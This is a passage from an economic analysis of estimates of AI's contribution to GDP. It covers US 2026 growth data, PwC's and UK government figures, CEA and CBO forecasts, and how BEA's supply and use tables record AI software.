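Growth picked up after Sacks's post, from 2.2% in the second quarter to 3.4% in BEA's first estimate for the third. Investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4% rate, software at 9.6% and R&D at 7.5% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the third-quarter estimate to 4.3%, mostly because of higher investment and consumer spending. Gross domestic income, which BEA calculates from incomes, grew by 4.4%, making it less likely that the strong GDP figure is a fluke of the spending data.

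Computer investment surged in the quarter with 4.3% growth, the fastest in three years, but imports surged too, so the quarter supports Sacks less than it appears to. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses the November data to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. BEA had revised both upwards, and their contributions to growth were about equal and opposite. By this count, AI's net contribution was roughly zero.

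Chinn subtracts more imports than Soto and colleagues do, since he includes semiconductors and does not set exports against imports. Some imported chips go into products other than servers, and some go into machines that American factories then export. Others may not have been used yet. His co-author James Hamilton found in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that the big difference from the previous quarter came from inventories. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists wholesalers and manufacturers as the largest contributors to the inventory increase. If part of that increase was imported chips and computers, Chinn's net figure is too low, because he subtracts them as imports without adding them back as inventories.

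Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, makes Sacks's mistake in reverse. It cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Eyler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter, and concludes that investment in AI is holding the American economy back. This counts the imports but ignores the investment they went into. An imported server neither raises nor reduces GDP. The analysts connect the surge in imports with a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due to take effect on 4 December, which would give firms a reason to buy early and stockpile.

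### Spending as a share of GDP

Growth contributions are a poor guide to the size of the build-out. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.31% of US GDP. Official investment data give a similar figure. Combined spending on computers and data centre construction was running at about $440 billion a year in early 2026, or 1.4% of GDP, up from less than $170 billion in September 2023.

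Neither number measures AI precisely. The official data include ordinary office computers. The companies' figures include data centres outside the United States and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the companies' figures leave out capacity leased from others, and this share is growing.

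Forecasters expect the share to rise quickly. In the spring of 2026, Morgan Stanley projected that the same five companies would spend $805 billion that year and $1.1 trillion in 2027 (Suresh, 2026, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*). That is about 2.5% of a $32 trillion GDP in 2026 and a little over 3% of GDP in 2027.

Sacks used these numbers in the same post as his 75%. He wrote that he had been predicting a 2% "tailwind to GDP growth" from AI capital spending, and that according to Morgan Stanley it would be more like 2.5% in 2026 and over 3% in 2027. Those percentages match the spending as a share of GDP almost exactly, so he appears to have mistaken that share for a contribution to growth. Only the increase in spending adds to growth. Spending would rise by $393 billion in 2026, from $412 billion to $805 billion, which is about 1.3% of 2025 GDP. In 2027 it would rise by $295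 billion, to $1.1 trillion, which is 0.9% of 2026 GDP. The contribution would therefore fall in 2027, while Sacks expected it to rise. Both estimated contributions are also too high, since they include imports, price increases and construction abroad.

Sacks argued that capital spending understates AI's effect. He said the figures cover only five companies and leave out start-ups and other investors. That is a fair criticism of the Morgan Stanley projection but not of the 75% figure, because BEA's investment categories cover every firm in the country. He also said the spending pays only for "token factories" (tokens are the units of text that AI models process), not for what they produce.

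Carpinelli and colleagues partly support him on this. They estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. At full use it would pay for itself in about a year or less, and annual sales of AI services from new data centres would soon match the investment in them. Those sales add directly to GDP only when they are final sales, not intermediate inputs. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most are final because few other businesses had adopted AI. That assumption has since weakened. In June 2026, 38% of American firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI.

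### Whether the money would have been spent anyway

Even a perfect measure of AI's net contribution would not show how much lower growth would have been without AI, because some of the workers, materials and money would have gone to other uses. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% rate in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline, so every other buyer of computers pays more. Many analysts also blame AI borrowing for most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates, though Baker has doubts.

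Housing is the sector most likely to have been squeezed out by AI investment. Residential investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes to data centres and Wiseman to high mortgage rates. Both can be right if AI borrowing is partly why rates are high, but housing has shrunk in six of the last seven quarters, and its weakness may have other causes too.

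Furman raised the same objection to his own 92% figure. Without the AI boom, he said, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. He guessed that this extra growth might have made up for about half of the growth from AI.

How much AI projects crowd out other projects depends on which resources they compete for. A server assembled in Mexico uses no American labour, so cancelling it would not free anyone to build houses. Chinn similarly argues that the United States produces few substitutes for these imports, so a company that stopped importing servers would not switch to domestic ones. AI projects compete for workers mainly to build data centres and power stations, which are built on site but contributed only 0.06 percentage points to growth in early 2026. Competition for construction workers can therefore hurt home builders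 while making little difference to GDP. Higher interest rates and chip prices affect many more firms, and if AI is responsible for them, they would account for most of the offset to AI's contribution to growth.

Counts of investment also omit an effect in the other direction. Baker thinks that AI drove gains in the stock market, and that these gains did much to raise consumer spending, which grew at a 3.8% rate in the first estimate for the third quarter. If he is right, a collapse in AI shares would make American households feel poorer and spend less, even if every server were imported. Sacks's warning about the danger of stopping AI would then be more plausible than the percentage he based it on.

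## National targets drawn from consultants' estimates

Neither Trump nor Sacks explained how he arrived at his percentage. Some of the figures used outside the United States come with a source, so readers can check what they originally measured. The best known comes from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, which estimated in 2017 that AI could make the world economy 14% larger in 2030. PwC later produced similar estimates for the Middle East. The British government has used figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a report written for Google.

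### How PwC arrived at 14%

The technical report behind the estimate is PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). In its baseline, world GDP grows from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. With AI, GDP in 2030 could be up to $15.7 trillion higher. That figure is a gain over the baseline, not AI's share of GDP. A gain of that size would raise average world growth from about 3% a year to about 4% and would equal 12% of the enlarged economy.

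PwC attributes $6.6 trillion of the gain to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to better products that lead consumers to buy more.

For the productivity part, PwC's economists needed to know how much more a worker produces when given more AI. They had no data on AI by industry, so they used the stock of software, databases, computers and machinery per job, mostly between 1997 and 2015. They estimated how labour productivity moved with this stock in six countries, each representing a region. In the United States, 1% more of this equipment per job was associated with 0.51% higher productivity. PwC multiplied this ratio, called an elasticity, by the increase in AI per worker that it expected by 2030. That increase depended on its predictions of how many jobs machines would take over, and on the assumption that firms would spend part of the wages they saved on more AI.

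| Region | Elasticity | Gain from productivity | Gain from better products | Total gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.94 | 13.3% | 12.8% | 26.1% |
| North America | 0.51 | 6.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Southern Europe | 0.20 | 4.1% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Developed Asia | 0.50 | 3.9% | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| Northern Europe | 0.21 | 2.3% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | – | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
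| Latin America | 0.10 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 5.4% |

The larger elasticities are hard to believe. In standard growth accounting, the elasticity for all capital, including buildings, equals capital's share of income, which is about 0.4. PwC's figures for software, computers and machinery alone are 0.51 for the United States and 0.94 for China. PwC removed long-run trends from the data so that two steadily rising series would not look related merely because both were rising. But an industry in a boom tends to produce more per hour and buy more equipment in the same year, so productivity gains attributed to the equipment may come from the boom instead. PwC also used estimates that were not statistically different from zero, including the American ones for finance and professional services, for consumer goods and hospitality, and for health and education, which together employ most American workers.

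The consumer part rests on even weaker evidence. PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer collected about 300 possible uses of AI and scored them from 1 to 5 for how far they would personalise products, improve quality and save time. PwC converted the personalisation scores into money using a Deloitte study in which consumers were willing to pay 25% more on average for a personalised product. For quality, it asked its own economists in Britain for their opinions.

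PwC fed both parts into a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations in which households, firms and governments trade and prices adjust until supply equals demand. In the model, better products raise profits, profits attract new firms, and competition between them lowers prices, so people can afford to buy more. Most of the $9.1 trillion comes from these new firms entering the market. PwC concedes that fewer firms may enter if existing firms keep almost exclusive control of data.

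PwC also had to assume how fast firms would adopt AI. It averaged a straight line and an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and it delayed adoption in regions with low scores on the Global Innovation Index. In the slowest scenario, the world takes until 2040 to reach the adoption expected in 2030, and the gain in 2030 is $11.2 trillion, or 9.8%. PwC calls this the minimum in all its scenarios. But the scenarios vary only the timing of adoption and the value of better quality, not the elasticity, so the true gain could easily be below 9.8%.

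PwC describes its result as the potential "size of the economic prize", not a forecast of growth. Its baseline continues past trends, which already include some benefit from earlier AI, so PwC finds it hard to tell how much of the gain is additional. PwC also left out technologies that nobody had yet conceived of. The original estimate predates ChatGPT by more than five years, and people who quote it today as a figure for generative AI are applying it to something PwC did not study.

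Other consultants published very different estimates at about the same time. PwC's report compares its results with those of Accenture, which expected AI to make US GDP 35% larger in 2035. Analysis Group, in a study funded by Facebook, estimated a worldwide effect of $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion over ten years. The top of that range is less than a fifth of what PwC expected for 2030 alone.

### Contributions "of GDP" in the Middle East

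PwC was less careful in its publicity than in its technical report. Its July 2017 press release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements*, says that GDP "will be 14% higher", omitting the technical report's "could be up to". It also says that AI "will contribute" $15.7 trillion, which could mean a share or a growth contribution just as easily as a gain.

In its global model, PwC assumed no adoption of AI in the "rest of world" region, where countries gain only through trade. It put India there, for example, because it lacked the data to model the country. For the Gulf states and Egypt, it made a separate estimate by similar methods. PwC's *US$320 billion by 2030?* puts AI's contribution in 2030 at $135.2 billion in Saudi Arabia, "equivalent to 12.4% of GDP", and at close to 14% of GDP in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Like the 14% for the world, these are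 gains over a baseline, but from that wording alone a reader could reasonably take them for the size of the AI industry. If the 12.4% is measured against the baseline, as in the global study, the Saudi gain would be 11% of the economy with AI included, and AI companies might produce only a small part of that gain.

Newspapers in the region repeated the ambiguous wording. Gulf News' *AI to contribute $320b to Middle East GDP by 2030* gives the regional total as "equivalent to 11 per cent of GDP". Fintech News went further and reported that AI would contribute 18.6% of GDP in the public sector and 15.2% in transport and logistics. PwC's industry percentages compare AI's contribution with each industry's output, not with the whole region's GDP, but PwC invited the mistake by heading the column "Contribution of AI to Middle East GDP by industry". The seven percentages add up to 99%, so if they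 were shares of the region's GDP, AI would account for nearly all of it. The $59 billion for the public sector is about 2% of the region's projected GDP.

PwC names no outside sponsor for the Middle East estimate, but it has a commercial interest in the subject. On the same page, it praises the AI strategies of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, tells their governments what to do next and offers consultations.

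PwC's *Strategic AI adoption and climate resilience could add US$232 billion* (2025) estimates that AI could raise the region's GDP by up to 8.3% by 2035. PwC's earlier estimate was 11% by 2030. The two imply almost the same extra growth, slightly more than 0.8 percentage points a year, because the earlier estimate covers twelve years and the newer one covers ten, starting in 2025. The two studies may not cover the same countries.

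### Three figures for the United Kingdom

In January 2025, the British government adopted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Its press release cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. These gains could be worth "up to an average £47bn" a year over a decade, according to the release as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*.

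An earlier description was more cautious. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an entry in its database of national policies, adds that the impact depends on the development and adoption of AI and that "realisation could be gradual". Similarly, ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption* says the UK would "ultimately" see gains of up to 1.5% a year. The plan as the government published it included neither qualification. Tech Monitor, previewing the speech by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, reported that he would claim the plan itself could deliver up to £47 billion a year. The IMF's percentage was for gains from AI, which British firms would presumably use to some extent without any plan.

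The conversion into pounds is also odd. £47 billion is 1.5% of about £3.1 trillion, roughly the UK's annual GDP, so it appears to be what a single year of faster growth would add. But growth accumulates, so if productivity grew by an extra 1.5 points every year, the gain would be about £47 billion in the first year and £94 billion in the second. After ten years the economy would be 16% larger than otherwise, a gain of more than £400 billion a year. Anyone who takes £47 billion as the whole annual benefit therefore greatly understates what the IMF's rate implies.

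The second British figure is £400 billion by 2030. Skills England, the government's skills agency, takes it from the Action Plan in its *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) and traces it to *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report that the consultancy Public First produced for Google, which sells AI. The UK government press release about the Skills England report credits only the Action Plan. Google uses the figure as well. In *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, Weinstein (2025) writes that the UK "stands to gain" £400 billion, but that half of this depends on workers adopting the technology. Neither version makes clear whether the sum is for one year or for all the years up to 2030. If it is for one year, it is 14% of the output the government projects for 2030.

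The third figure is the only one for which the government has published its working. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) begins with an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade. Officials compounded this rate over ten years and then scaled it down for 2030, when fewer firms will have adopted AI than in 2034:

gain in 2030 = gain in 2034 × (adoption in 2030 ÷ adoption in 2034)

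In the medium scenario, an extra 0.97% a year makes output 10.1% higher in 2034. Adoption grows by a constant percentage each year, from 5% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2030 and 47% in 2034. Adoption in 2030 is 40.8% of its 2034 level, so the output gain in 2030 is 40.8% of the 2034 gain, or 4.1%. Officials applied this to a projected £2,840 billion of gross value added (slightly less than GDP) and got £117 billion. The same formula gives the ends of the range, which the government rounds to £55 billion and £140 billion.

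| Scenario | Extra growth per year | Adoption in 2030 | Adoption in 2034 | Gain in 2034 | Gain in 2030 | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.39% | 14.7% | 30% | 4.0% | 1.9% | £55 billion |
| Medium | 0.97% | 19.2% | 47% | 10.1% | 4.1% | £117 billion |
| Rapid | 1.27% | 22.2% | 60% | 13.5% | 5.0% | £141 billion |

This figure is a gain over a baseline taken from official growth forecasts, and a reader can check every step. The method counts some of the benefit twice if the forecasters had already allowed for AI. On the other hand, the OECD assumed no significant improvement in AI's capabilities, and AI has improved a great deal since it published its estimate in June 2025. The government calls the result "highly uncertain".

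Two UK government publications repeat the estimate without that warning. A press release about free AI training courses gives only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". The *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published in June, gives the full range. It also acknowledges that intensive use of AI across the economy still seems some way off, which casts some doubt on PwC's estimate as well. PwC expected adoption to accelerate around 2021 or 2022, and it expected Northern Europe, which it represented with British data, to be among the fastest adopters.

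### Whether such figures direct investment

A government could reply that it uses these ambitious numbers to show ministries, companies and investors that the country is serious about AI, not as forecasts. If they respond by investing, the numbers have served their purpose even if the gain turns out smaller. Clifford makes a related argument in the Action Plan. He writes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but that investing too little seems much riskier than investing too much, which he calls an "asymmetric bet". This argument is reasonable and does not depend on a precise estimate of GDP.

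There is little sign, though, that Britain's investment plans depend on the GDP figures. Clifford recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, citing trends in computing and the capacity needed to train several models a year. The recommendation would have been the same if the press release had given a figure of £20 billion or £100 billion. A year later, in the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers measured success by the 38 of 50 actions they had completed, £28.2 billion of investment in "AI Growth Zones" and more than a million training courses.

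Targets of that kind direct investment better because officials can see whether they have met them. PwC lists several from the Gulf. Dubai wants to build 25% of its buildings with 3D printing by 2030 and to make 25% of its transport autonomous, and Saudi Arabia aimed to give 70% of its citizens a unified digital health record by 2020. Officials can't check a gain over a baseline in this way, because nobody will know what the UAE's GDP in 2030 would have been without AI.

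Judging the asymmetric bet requires some idea of the difference that policy makes, which is much smaller than the total effect of AI. In PwC's model, the world gains $11.2 trillion in 2030 even if adoption takes ten years longer. By preventing such a delay, governments could add at most another $4.5 trillion, less than a third of the headline figure. For the UK, the gap between slow and rapid adoption is about £85 billion, and part of it depends on whether companies develop complementary software. Individual programmes have much smaller effects. The press release for the UK's programme to train 10 million workers quoted £140 billion, but the government estimates that the training would add over £7.5 billion a year, assuming that each worker becomes 1% more productive.

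## What official forecasters assume about AI

Public bodies also make their own forecasts. In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) advises the president and makes the case for his policies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, tells Congress how much the government is likely to collect, spend and borrow. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, forecasts growth to help it set interest rates.

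### Nine estimates in a White House report

The CEA's January 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, takes its title from the period when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In it, the CEA asks whether AI could open a similar gap and collects nine estimates of how AI could affect GDP. These come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Robin Hanson, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), Oxford Economics, McKinsey, PwC, Goldman Sachs, and two research teams led by Cristian Alonso and Iñaki Aldasoro.

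The table leaves out Hanson. Its last column converts each gain into the extra growth needed if the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Estimate | Gain in GDP | Period | Region | Extra growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US | 0.1–0.2 |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | US | 0.2 |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | US | 0.2–0.5 |
| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | World | – |
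| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | US | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | World | 0.7 |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 years | World | 0.1–1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | US | 1.9–3.9 |

These are all gains over a baseline, whereas Hanson's figure of at least 45% is an annual growth rate for a world in which AI can do every human task. At 45% a year, an economy doubles in less than two years and is about 41 times its original size after ten. The CEA nevertheless gives the range of all the estimates as 1% to more than 45%, which puts Hanson's growth rate on the same scale as the other figures. The CEA says that AI that can do every human task is generally outside the scope of its analysis.

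For comparison, the CEA cites a 2010 study's estimate that the IT revolution raised US GDP by about 14%. Five of the nine estimates for AI are below that even at the top of their ranges. Among the ten-year estimates in the table, only Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate reaches the 25% that Trump named eight months later, if his figure is read as a gain.

The CEA does not adopt any of these estimates as its own forecast, but it calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". The investment figure does not rule them out. A rate of 1.3% a year, sustained for six months, raises GDP by about 0.65%, and Soto and colleagues' figures, which subtract imports of computers, imply a little over half that. More importantly, the low estimates concern how much more the economy will produce after ten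 years of using AI. Servers bought in 2025 count towards that year's investment even if they are never put to good use.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has a similar problem. The CEA likens its 1.3% to the scale of railway investment, but admits in a footnote that it could not find the same statistic for railways. It instead found American railway investment as a share of GDP, which rose from 0.2% in 1830 to 0.9% in 1839 and peaked at 2.6% in 1854. The equivalent for AI is the capital spending of the five largest technology companies, which was about 1.3% of GDP in 2025, or half the railway peak. If Morgan Stanley's projection for 2026 is right, the share will be about 2.5% this year. The comparison is therefore reasonable for the size of the build-out, but it doesn't measure what the economy will gain from it.

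### The CBO's tenth of a point

CBO added AI to its main forecast in February 2026. Its previous annual outlook had not highlighted generative AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. CBO had called even the direction of AI's effects on revenue and spending uncertain in an earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*.

CBO now assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. By 2036 this makes output 1% higher than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026).

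CBO uses the number in a calculation much like Solow's. It projects potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, from separate forecasts of labour, capital and TFP (CBO 2025). In its February outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people and firms adopt generative AI. Third Way also mentions increased investment in the technology. The resulting 1% is close to the lowest estimates in the CEA's collection, those of Acemoglu and Penn Wharton.

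The tenth of a point is only part of AI's effect in CBO's forecast. New data centres count as capital, so they should raise output through the capital part of the model. CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9% in 2026, largely because of data centres, advanced computers and intellectual property, according to *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026).

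CBO projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, equal to 6.7% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46 trillion. At one per cent of GDP, AI would account for roughly $460 billion of output. If the government collected 17.8% of this in revenue, the same proportion as for the rest of GDP, it would receive about $80 billion extra that year.

AI has a minor influence on growth in the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts average growth at 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, and AI's addition to total factor productivity supplies about one-eighteenth of that. An ageing population and lower immigration reduce growth. CBO expects potential GDP growth to slow from 2.1% a year up to 2030 to 1.8% afterwards, because output per member of the labour force will grow more slowly. If the spread of AI dominated the forecast, one would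 expect potential GDP growth to speed up.

### How wide CBO's range is

CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, and the same chance that nominal GDP will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2036. After twelve years, an economy growing at the upper rate would be 32% larger than one growing at the lower rate. Part of that difference would be inflation, but the range is wide enough for AI to add far more than 1%, or nothing. Bove reports that CBO lists growth from AI among the key uncertainties in its forecast.

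The agency also estimated how faster productivity growth would affect the federal debt. Its main projection in 2025 had debt rising from 100% of GDP to 156% by 2055. In an alternative projection, productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster and debt reaches only 113%. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) attributes the faster growth to AI. After thirty years, the extra half-point a year makes GDP about 16% larger, which by itself would reduce the debt ratio from 156% to about 134%. The rest of the reduction has to come from lower borrowing, because a larger economy produces more tax revenue.

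### The Federal Reserve and Elon Musk on 2027

The Fed's policymakers published projections on 16 September 2026. Their median forecast for growth in 2027 was 2.4%, and individual forecasts ranged from 2% to 2.9%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Each policymaker's growth forecast includes any effect they expect from AI, but the projections don't list that effect separately.

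In its January update, CBO (2026) forecast 1.8% for 2027. CBO finalised its numbers on 3 December 2025, more than nine months before the Fed's projections, and was already more pessimistic than the Fed at the time (American Action Forum, *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*). It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 0.6-point gap to AI.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, guessed on X that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%, "Maybe even more". He posted this two days after the Fed published its projections and a day before Trump's post about 25%. Musk did not explain how he arrived at the 4% figure, which is 1.1 points above the most optimistic Fed policymaker's projection. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) describes it as far above any mainstream forecast. The News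 International reports that he also guessed in September that AI could expand the world economy by 20–30%.

Musk's forecast can be checked because it gives a date. By early 2028, BEA will have published its first estimate of growth in 2027, which will show whether it was near 4%. A single quarter at that pace would prove little, since BEA's estimate of 25 November already puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.3%. His claim that AI will be the cause is harder to check.

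Two extra points of growth in one year also seem hard to explain. On Morgan Stanley's figures, the increase in the five big companies' capital spending in 2027 equals about 0.9% of GDP, before subtracting imports. More than half of Musk's boost would therefore have to come from other investment, sales of AI services to final buyers, or firms that produce more because they use AI. Today's growth of about 2% already includes some contribution from AI, so AI's total contribution would have to exceed two points.

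### The same rates over ten years

Annual rates that look similar lead to very different economies. If AI adds x to a growth rate that would otherwise be g, the gain after n years is

gain = ((1 + g + x) ÷ (1 + g))^n − 1

The table uses g = 1.8% and n = 10. The last column applies each gain to an economy of just under $46 trillion, roughly CBO's projection for 2036 without AI.

| Extra growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Gain after ten years | Value in 2036 |
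|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | CBO's main forecast | 1.0% | $0.5 trillion |
| 0.5 points | CBO's alternative projection of 2025 | 5.0% | $2.3 trillion |
| 1 point | Close to the British government's medium scenario | 10.3% | $4.7 trillion |
| 1.5 points | Top of the IMF estimate that Britain cited in 2025 | 15.8% | $7.2 trillion |
| 2 points | Musk's forecast for 2027, repeated every year | 21.5% | $9.8 trillion |

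The two British rates describe a different economy, and the IMF's figure assumes full adoption of AI, so they are included only to show scale. Musk's forecast covers one year, while CBO's covers ten. Even if AI added two percentage points to growth in 2027 and nothing afterwards, GDP would stay about 2% higher than otherwise. Musk therefore expects AI to raise GDP twice as much in one year as CBO expects it to in ten.

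### Why budget forecasters move slowly

Lawder and Cowan report that in early 2026, Trump administration officials predicted growth of 3–4% for the year, and some recent predictions for the first quarter exceeded 6%. BEA's third estimate for that quarter was 2.1%. The officials' predictions had no direct cost to the government, but it would have had to borrow to cover the shortfall if Congress had planned taxes and spending around them.

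The administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be 12% larger than at CBO's 1.8%. A change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth alters deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to a paper by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarised in *美国生产率增长非AI驱动* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. By that estimate, if CBO assumed that AI would add one percentage point to annual productivity growth and it added only 0.1, the government would borrow about $2.7 trillion more than Congress had planned for. An error in the other direction would leave Congress with more money than it had planned for, which is much easier to deal with than a shortfall.

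CBO also gives little weight to unlikely but very large gains, because it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. If there were an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year and a 20% chance that it adds 2 points, the average would be 0.48 points, but the middle outcome would still be 0.1. A forecaster using this method could therefore publish 0.1 while believing that AI might transform the economy. The 20% chance matters more than the published number to someone deciding how much to prepare for such a transformation.

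Forecasters who wait for productivity data will recognise a boom late. The CEA calls TFP a lagging indicator and notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. AI also changes quickly between forecasts. The CEA reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years, a pace at which it would more than triple between one February outlook and the next.

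Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, thinks the agency's figure is too low. He told The Center Square that he would include "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" if he were writing a forecast now, though he doubts that anybody can know the right number. CBO expects productivity to grow by an average of 1.1% a year over the next three decades. Because the effects of AI are uncertain, Elmendorf wants the government to expand training and job placement before anyone knows how many workers it will displace.

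Phillip Swagel, CBO's current director, partly agrees. At a Minneapolis Fed conference in October 2026, he said that CBO had detected an increase in TFP, and that its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth. He did not give a number. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, also reports his rough estimate that real growth would have to reach 5–6% a year to stabilise the debt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said 3% would be enough, and Penn Wharton estimates 3.5–4%. To raise growth from 1.8% to 5–6%, AI would have to add more than 30 times as much as CBO assumed in February.

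Faster growth also has effects that reduce its benefit to the budget. CBO expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade partly because productivity will grow faster, and Swagel pointed out that higher wages eventually raise Social Security payments. Bove (2026) reports in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* that longer lives, a shrinking labour force and a possible AI arms race could offset some of the savings from AI.

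Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner modelled several such possibilities. In their most severe scenario, AI permanently displaces workers and income shifts almost entirely to the owners of capital. Federal debt in 2056 is about 126% of GDP, compared with 175% in CBO's projection. But that assumes the government does nothing for people who lose their jobs, which Elmendorf neither expects nor recommends.

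Luck, by contrast, criticizes CBO for counting gains from AI before they exist. He attributes the recent rise in productivity growth to firms shedding workers they had kept during the pandemic, and warns of up to $2.2 trillion in additional borrowing if that effect runs out. Only a small part of this sum depends on CBO's assumption about AI. By Luck's own rule, removing the tenth of a point for AI would add about $300 billion to ten-year deficits. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) puts those deficits at $24.4 trillion. The rest of the $2.2 trillion depends on whether productivity keeps growing for other reasons. In his paper's summary, Luck proposes better statistics on the digital economy as the remedy. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a bill to collect more data on AI.

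## How statisticians try to count the AI industry

The official accounts have no line for AI, so a bill to collect more data on it would not be enough to produce its share of GDP. For the same reason, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate AI's effects indirectly, for example by comparing industries' use of AI with their productivity.

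### Three programs in the supply and use tables

BEA calculates value added by industry from two linked tables. The supply table shows how much of each product comes from each industry and from abroad. The use table shows who buys each product, how much each industry pays its workers, and how much it keeps as operating surplus, which is roughly profit before depreciation. Statisticians can trace a purchase through both tables to find its effect on production, spending and income.

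Highfill and colleagues do this for three programs, each worth $100. In the first, a telecommunications company buys an AI customer-service program from a software designer. The designer spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, which leaves $80 of value added, and its suppliers add the other $20. The use table records the $100 as business investment in software.

In the second case, the telecommunications company builds the program with its existing staff. Nobody sells anything, so BEA has to put a value on the new asset. It records $50 of R&D investment for developing the AI and $50 of software investment for the program that applies it. The whole $100 appears as the company's operating surplus.

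The third case is the code generator described earlier. Its $25 rent appears in the use table as an intermediate input, and the finished program counts as $100 of software investment.

| | Bought from a designer | Built in-house | Written with a rented AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output of all industries | $120 | $100 | $125 |
| Intermediate inputs | $20 | $0 | $25 |
| Value added (GDP) | $100 | $100 | $100 |
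| Employees' pay | $60 | – | $75 |
| Operating surplus | $40 | $100 | $25 |
| Where the AI appears | Software investment | R&D and software investment | Intermediate inputs |

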